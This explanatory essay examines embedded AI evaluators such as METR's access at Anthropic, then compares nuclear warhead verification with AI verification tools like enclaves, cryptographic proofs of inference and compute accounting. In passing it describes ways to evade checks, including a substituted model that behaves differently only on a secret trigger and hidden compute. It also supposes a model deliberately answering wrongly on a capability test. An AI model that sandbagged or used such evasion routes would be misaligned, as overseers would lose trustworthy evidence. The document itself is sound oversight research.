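On 15 October 2026, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators would study it and report their evidence and conclusions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

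| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes in | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each organisation |
| Who decides on publication | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What the company can remove | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Confidential information |

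EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied the METR team with equipment and a workspace. Writing for the French technology site Clubic, Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company would be unable to block the evaluators' conclusions. But METR's November assessment showed that a company without a veto can still remove the evidence that would persuade a sceptic to believe a report. That assessment began two months before Anthropic announced these terms, so the next one will be a better test of how narrow the redactions are.

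OpenAI's agreements bring in more kinds of expertise. Transluce builds tools for studying AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting their internal workings. Several assessors could also disagree in public. But because each has a separate scope, all four could miss a problem that falls between two scopes. A delay in reporting may matter more for AI than for a missile base, since a company might replace the model within a few months.

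Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, which will embed staff at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

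### Can a guest be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, only has authority that Anthropic could take away, and has ties to the company that would disqualify an accountant from auditing it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also shares a research centre with some of them.

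In another example, from the November assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

Gyges was writing in September, before METR published findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic. METR had already called the evidence in the company's February report inadequate. This record is some evidence that friendships have not kept METR from criticising Anthropic, though it doesn't show what METR might have written without those friendships. METR's staffing may improve, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

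The lack of authority is harder to answer. Midway through METR's stay, Anthropic called off a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. Whatever the reason, METR could only report that the check had not happened, whereas a missile inspector whose host closed a building halfway through a visit could have cited a treaty.

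METR has acknowledged that this dependence affects its work. In the four-company study, it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is normal editing. But including a weak claim that flattered a company would not have risked damaging relations, so the pressure favours the companies. METR also acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

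Funding creates a similar problem. METR was unpaid, but Anthropic is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that Anthropic is right.

Other critics worry less about who the evaluators are than about what they can establish. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. On this view, even an evaluator working inside a company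 can offer only an opinion, and standards for judging such opinions will develop slowly if the evidence stays secret.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted part of this criticism. Brinsa reports that he found many of METR's conclusions close to his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That argument is serious for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions served which purpose.

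Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, if nobody in Congress leaked it.

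## Ways to inspect without exposing the secret

When Anthropic redacted METR's best evidence, readers had to either trust METR's judgement or disregard it. To avoid this problem, arms controllers have long sought a device that shows an inspector whether the host is complying and nothing else. Engineers are now building similar tools for AI.

### A green light instead of the data

The radiation from a nuclear warhead can reveal details of its design, so governments do not want rivals to record it. An information barrier measures and analyses the radiation without showing the inspector the data. The inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.

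The two sides must first agree on what counts as a pass. They can use either a list of attributes or a template, according to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

An attribute test checks a few agreed properties. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a device to confirm that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium weighed more than 2 kilograms, and that it had the low share of plutonium-240 typical of weapons. In 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials a similar device that checked six attributes. The Russian device was demonstrated in 2009 on kilogram quantities of plutonium.

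Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that the host knows exactly what such a test will miss. If the threshold is 2 kilograms, the host could remove almost half the plutonium from a warhead containing 4 kilograms and still get a green light.

A template test compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides already accept as real. This is harder to cheat and needs little data. An American system called TRIS uses only 16 numbers (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). Its predecessor has confirmed the identity of plutonium cores at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas since 1994, though there the United States has been checking its own weapons.

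A template is reliable only if the reference warhead is genuine. Inspectors could pick a deployed missile at random and use its warhead as the reference, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on its own missiles.

### The zero-knowledge warhead test

An information barrier still collects the secret data before hiding it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a test that never records the secret. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

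The test fires neutrons through an object at a row of detectors. Each detector contains droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so it needs no electronics. Denser parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly adds to each detector beforehand exactly the number of bubbles needed to cancel out the picture.

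Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles if nothing stood in the beam.

| Detector | Bubbles added beforehand | Added by real warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total with fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 880 | 120 | 1,000 | 270 | 1,150 |
| Right | 360 | 640 | 1,000 | 640 | 1,000 |

The test then goes as follows:

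1. The host brings the reference warhead, the object under test and two covered sets of preloaded detectors. It says that both objects and both sets are identical.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which object.
3. The host exposes both objects to the beam, and each side measures the beam with its own instrument.
4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the host is honest, every detector has about 1,000.

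Counts of this size vary randomly by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a total of 1,150 would stand out. A cheating host could prepare a special set for the fake, with 730 bubbles in the centre instead of 880. If the inspector puts that set behind the fake, every total comes to 1,000 and the cheating goes undetected. If the inspector puts it behind the real warhead, the centre totals are 850 and 1,150. The host therefore has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and about 97% over five rounds.

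The random variation must not reveal anything either. If the host added exactly 880 bubbles every time, only the warhead's 120 would vary, by about 11. An inspector who repeated the test could infer the secret number from that spread. The host therefore adds its bubbles with a neutron beam too, so they vary in the same way and the total varies exactly as it would with nothing in the beam.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extend the calculation to larger groups. If there are n objects including the reference, and a mismatch escapes notice with probability β, a cheating host escapes with a probability of at most:

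1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

With ten objects and a β of 10%, this is 19%. Repeating the test with a new random assignment would reduce it to about 4%.

They also built the system and tested it on aluminium and steel cubes instead of a warhead. When the cubes matched the reference arrangement, the counts varied around 1,191 as chance would predict. The system clearly detected three of four altered arrangements. The evidence against the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was weaker because a matching arrangement would give such a result about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material.

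Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, observe in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the test proves only that objects are identical. Without a trusted reference warhead, the objects could all be empty containers. They also note that a failed test can leak secrets. If the beam never came on, the centre detector would show 880 bubbles, and the inspector could subtract that from 1,000 to get the warhead's 120. Even a slight misalignment could reveal the edges of parts.

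One remedy is to let the host check the detectors privately before the inspector sees them. To stop the host from altering the results, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests photographing the detectors before the host's check and developing the film only afterward.

### Trusting the device

Both sides have to trust the device. The host wants to be sure that it does not leak secrets, and the inspector wants to be sure that a passing result is genuine. The device will probably stay on the host's premises between visits, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it.

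Modern electronics are hard to inspect because a chip can hold millions of parts too small for X-rays to show. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a device without chips. It uses about 500 ordinary components, each roughly a centimetre in size, which either side could X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal.

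The device counts neutrons in one energy range that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and in another where uranium absorbs few. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference about six times the measurement error. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam adds protection. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors can then at most work out the combined contents of the foil and the object.

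The samples were thin sheets, much simpler than a warhead, and Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested whether the device would catch an object of the wrong shape. Someone could still rig the detector or its power supply.

To protect the host from a rigged device, the inspectors could supply n copies. The host would take apart all but two, chosen at random, and the two sides would use the survivors interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that tampering goes undetected at:

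2 / (n(n − 1))

With ten copies, the formula gives about a 2% chance that two rigged copies both survive. But if one rigged copy were enough to steal a secret, it would survive 20% of the time.

None of these devices has been tested against a real adversary, because no state has yet tried to confirm that another has dismantled its warheads under an arms control agreement.

### Testing a model without handing it over

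The AI equivalent of an information barrier is an interface that runs an auditor's analysis on the company's computers and returns only the results. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes work by OpenMined on a version that also hides the auditor's questions from the company. Hiding the questions would let a government use tests based on classified information about weapons, and would prevent the company from training its model on those questions. The account does not include the system's running cost or the largest model it can handle.

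An interface does not prove that the company ran the analysis on the right model. In the 1967 American field test, staff who controlled the laboratory fooled inspectors almost every time.

A secure enclave is a protected area within a chip that encrypts the data it is working on and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of what software it is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could use enclaves to run only code that both had approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. The countries could also check that the weights in the test matched those in the released model.

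Hardware attestation requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer, and in how they manage its encryption keys. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the security promised for Nvidia's H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a customer renting a cloud server, but a state that wanted to cheat would own the building and could open the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the gap between commercial attestation and the kind a treaty would need "substantial" but narrowing.

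According to the workshop account, current enclaves are also generally impractical for the most powerful models because their weights take up several terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them, and the system would also have to protect the data passing between them. Anthropic and the security firm Irregular have published design principles for running AI models confidentially, but that publication doesn't include a test of such a system.

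### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the chip. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer from the question asked. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Producing the proof is the most computationally demanding step. The table combines figures from noze, Anchuri (2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*), and an online survey by dcolley (2026, *Verifiable AI Inference*) with Anthropic's account of its prototype.

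| Method | Published cost | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, full proof (2024) | About 15 minutes to produce a proof | 13 billion parameters |
| NANOZK (2026) | 24 milliseconds to check one layer of the model | A very small test model |
| Anchuri's sampled proof (2026) | Milliseconds instead of minutes, but with larger proofs | 7 billion parameters |
| Anthropic's prototype (2026) | Not published | Anthropic's production system |

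If each proof takes 15 minutes, one machine could produce 96 a day, far too few for a popular chatbot. noze could derive only one ratio of proving time to running time from the work it reviewed: proving took 75 times as long as running for a small network. But the computation needed for proofs has been falling, and real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years, according to the workshop account.

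A company might only need to prove which model produced a sample of its answers. Suppose it had to record all its answers and then provide this proof for a random 1% of them. If it had secretly used another model for 300 answers, it would have about a 95% chance of being caught.

Anchuri applies the same idea within a single answer. The company commits to a record of the calculation, and the checker asks to see a few randomly chosen parts. This takes much less computation, but a small change to the calculation is more likely to escape notice. Anchuri also describes how a referee could settle a dispute between two servers that give different answers, by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the calculation to find the first step on which they disagree. This would take about 20 rounds for a calculation of a million steps. It works only if one of the servers is honest.

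Even a good proof system reveals some information. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists what its design would reveal, including the length of a model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its output and when the company updates the model. Companies' ordinary interfaces already reveal some of this.

Anthropic has come closest to using such checks at full scale. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a goal of prototyping "provable inference". On 19 October 2026 the company reported that its prototype ran on production systems and checked that outputs came from a specific set of weights. It also reported that it had begun signing all its internal traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and that the signatures had caught one rare, harmless fault. A signature can show that nobody altered the text between two machines, but not which model wrote it.

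Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks "provable inference" suggests too narrow an approach. The roadmap does not specify the method, its cost, its error rate, or whether outsiders could check the results. The roadmap therefore gives more support to the claim that a company can monitor itself for tampering than to the claim that an auditor could catch the company cheating.

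### Checking for a swapped model

dcolley notes that contracts for AI services typically do not tie the model a customer pays for to the weights that actually run. An auditor who has approved one model therefore needs some way to tell whether the company is serving another.

The most direct test is to rerun a sample of questions on the audited weights, in a secure place, and compare the answers. Rerunning 1% of the questions would need about 1% more computing, plus the cost of the secure machines. But the answers may not match exactly even when the weights are the same, because a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different result. According to the workshop account, Roy Rinberg of Harvard has presented a prototype that overcomes this problem.

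An auditor with only black-box access can compare how often the audited model and a substitute give particular answers. Suppose the audited model says "yes" to a certain question 60% of the time and the substitute says it 50%. The auditor could tell them apart with about 270 queries, with a 5% chance of error either way. If the company used the substitute for only a tenth of its traffic, the overall rate would be 59%, and the auditor would need about 26,000 queries. A substitute that differed only when it received a secret trigger would pass this test however many ordinary questions the auditor asked.

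### Records of what chips did

Governments checking a limit on training would want to know what a whole data centre had been used for. One approach is compute accounting, in which the operator declares all its work, inspectors rerun a sample to check it, and the operator shows that its chips had too little time left for a forbidden training run.

A power meter could help check the total, but not very precisely. Suppose a data centre draws 12 megawatts, and its operator attributes 10 to declared work and 2 to overheads. If the operator could do the declared work with 9, it could use the remaining megawatt for something secret. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes a tamper-proof meter and still finds that the meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place.

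Recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster would reveal more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to compare the recording with the declared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes having several different trusted machines redo the recorded calculations, so that rigging one would not defeat the check.

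Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler physical limit. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but restrict how much data the group exchanges with the outside. Answering users takes little data, since a page of text is a few kilobytes. Training across many such groups usually takes far more. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of updates would be about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. This check would not require access to anyone's code, but it would weaken as developers found ways to train with less communication.

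Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around both the chip-based and sensor-based methods until there is much more research and investment.

### How much a yes or no can reveal

Inspectors could learn a lot from a series of yes-or-no answers, even if each one reveals very little. Suppose they could ask whether a training run had used more than a certain amount of computing, and could choose a new amount each time. By halving the possible range with each question, they could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size in ten questions. An agreement would therefore have to limit the questions inspectors can ask as well as the answers they receive.

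Daley cites work on "minimal disclosure" that reduced such leaks in six verification tasks, but does not name the tasks or say how large the reductions were. Daley wants future tests to include repeated questions and attempts to combine the answers with other data.

### Undeclared clusters and dangerous abilities

All these tools start with something the host has declared. Glaser and Goldston distinguish checking that declared warheads are real from checking that there are no hidden ones, and they call the second task "(very) important, but not discussed here". Hidden activity was also a problem for the IAEA in Iraq, where it checked declared uranium while a secret programme went on nearby.

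A country could similarly declare 100,000 chips and supply perfect records for them while using another 5,000 elsewhere. Because few companies make chips, Scher and Thiergart would track them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. But this would miss chips that had disappeared before tracking began. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that AI research needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace, so it would be harder to detect than the weapons work that earlier treaties covered. It recommends protected channels, with rewards where possible, for whistleblowers, who might know about a project that no device was monitoring.

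These tools also cannot determine whether a model is dangerous. An enclave could prove that a model scored 30% on a biology test, but not that the test covered the right knowledge or that the score reflected the model's full ability. If a model deliberately gave a wrong answer, a cryptographic proof would confirm only that the model had produced it. Baker and colleagues accept that governments able to verify a limit on computing or a test score still need separate research to decide whether that limit makes anyone safer.
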